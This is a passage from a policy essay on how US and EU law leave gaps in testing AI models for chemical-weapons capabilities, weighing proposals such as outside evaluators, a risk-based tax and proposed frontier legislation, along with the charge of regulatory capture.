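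The United States seems to have no federal law that requires AI developers to test whether their models can help with chemical weapons or to disclose the results. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of litigation makes the rules in California and New York less secure.

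Sofi objects that none of the European or American laws specifically covers evaluations of a model's weapons capabilities. This is largely true of the American laws, since a developer can comply by publishing a general framework and summaries without running any particular chemical test. The objection is weaker for Europe, where signatories send the AI Office reports that include their evaluations. Even there, the rules set no minimum number of chemical tests, and a company might satisfy them with evidence mostly about biology.

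### Who falls outside

Most vendors of specialised chemistry software fall outside all these laws. The European and American rules apply to models trained with enormous computing power on broad data for many tasks. A computer that performs ten trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to reach California's threshold. Small companies can build useful generative molecular models with a tiny fraction of that computing power, and the model in the 2022 experiment ran on a 2015 computer.

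Lowering the computing threshold would not solve this. A threshold low enough to cover a molecule designer would also cover thousands of harmless programs, because a chemistry tool's danger depends on what it does and hardly at all on its size. Legislators would need to define the capability they want to regulate, such as the ability to plan workable new routes to difficult molecules. The EU AI Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which spares universities paperwork but leaves some of the most specialised tools outside its scope.

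Journals, conferences and preprint servers also fall outside these laws, because they do not develop models. An editor can publish a paper with a dangerous model attached without breaking any of them. There are good reasons to keep it that way, since a government office that approved chemistry papers would delay much harmless research. But the law therefore leaves publishers and small vendors almost entirely to self-regulation, and many of them have done less than the large AI companies.

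### Proposals for binding rules

Sofi proposes requiring developers to submit their evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He also wants permanent channels between AI companies and institutions such as the OPCW. Submitting evaluations to specialists instead of publishing them would let companies include details that would be dangerous in a public report.

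The OPCW has the right expertise but no authority over companies, so a national laboratory would be a more practical recipient, at least at first. The laboratory could pass general findings to the OPCW. The recipient would also need the power to ask for better tests. Otherwise it might receive the kind of evidence companies already publish, such as conflicting opinions from three experts on how much a model helps with chemistry.

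*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) proposes economic incentives, on the grounds that weapons risk resembles pollution. A developer has a financial reason to pay for a safeguard only if it costs less than the developer's own share of the harm it prevents. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, a tenth of which would fall on the developer. The developer would spend $10 million to save $5 million, although society would gain $40 million overall. A tax on the harm that falls on others would give the developer a financial reason to adopt the safeguard.

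Pan and Cheng suggest a global tax that rises with a model's evaluated contribution to weapons risks. Companies could lower their tax by funding work against proliferation, and governments could offer responsible developers tax credits and easier trade in computer chips. The logic is sound, but the tax requires quantifying these risks, which Pan and Cheng accept may not be possible. Nobody can yet estimate, even roughly, how much a given model increases the chance of a chemical attack. A company could also lower its tax by funding research on detectors and still release a model without safeguards. Trade benefits for developers that meet a minimum standard seem more workable, since a government would only have to decide whether a company had met it.

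Some developers now ask for binding rules. Anthropic's February policy said that third parties should ideally decide which frontier developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. In November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

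Amodei's main concern is the speed of AI development, but outside testing and resident evaluators could also help prevent chemical weapons. Evaluators inside a company could see the results it withholds from its public reports and ask why it ran so few chemical tests. The 90-day waiting period might give them time to run some tests of their own, though a laboratory trial would usually take longer.

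David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already pays for classifiers, specialists and outside reviews, so a law requiring them of everyone would add less to its costs than to a newcomer's. A large company's lawyers can also help write the details of the law.

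But the plan is not wrong just because it would benefit Anthropic. Hovde and colleagues answer the same charge about DNA screening by arguing that uniform standards can prevent regulatory capture. Clear rules make it harder for a powerful company to negotiate special treatment, and cheap shared tools keep costs down for small companies. The equivalent in chemistry would be a free, well-tested filter for known warfare agents and a public laboratory that evaluates small developers' models without charge. Start-ups could then comply cheaply, and lawmakers could extend the rules to specialised chemistry software without driving its smaller vendors out of business.
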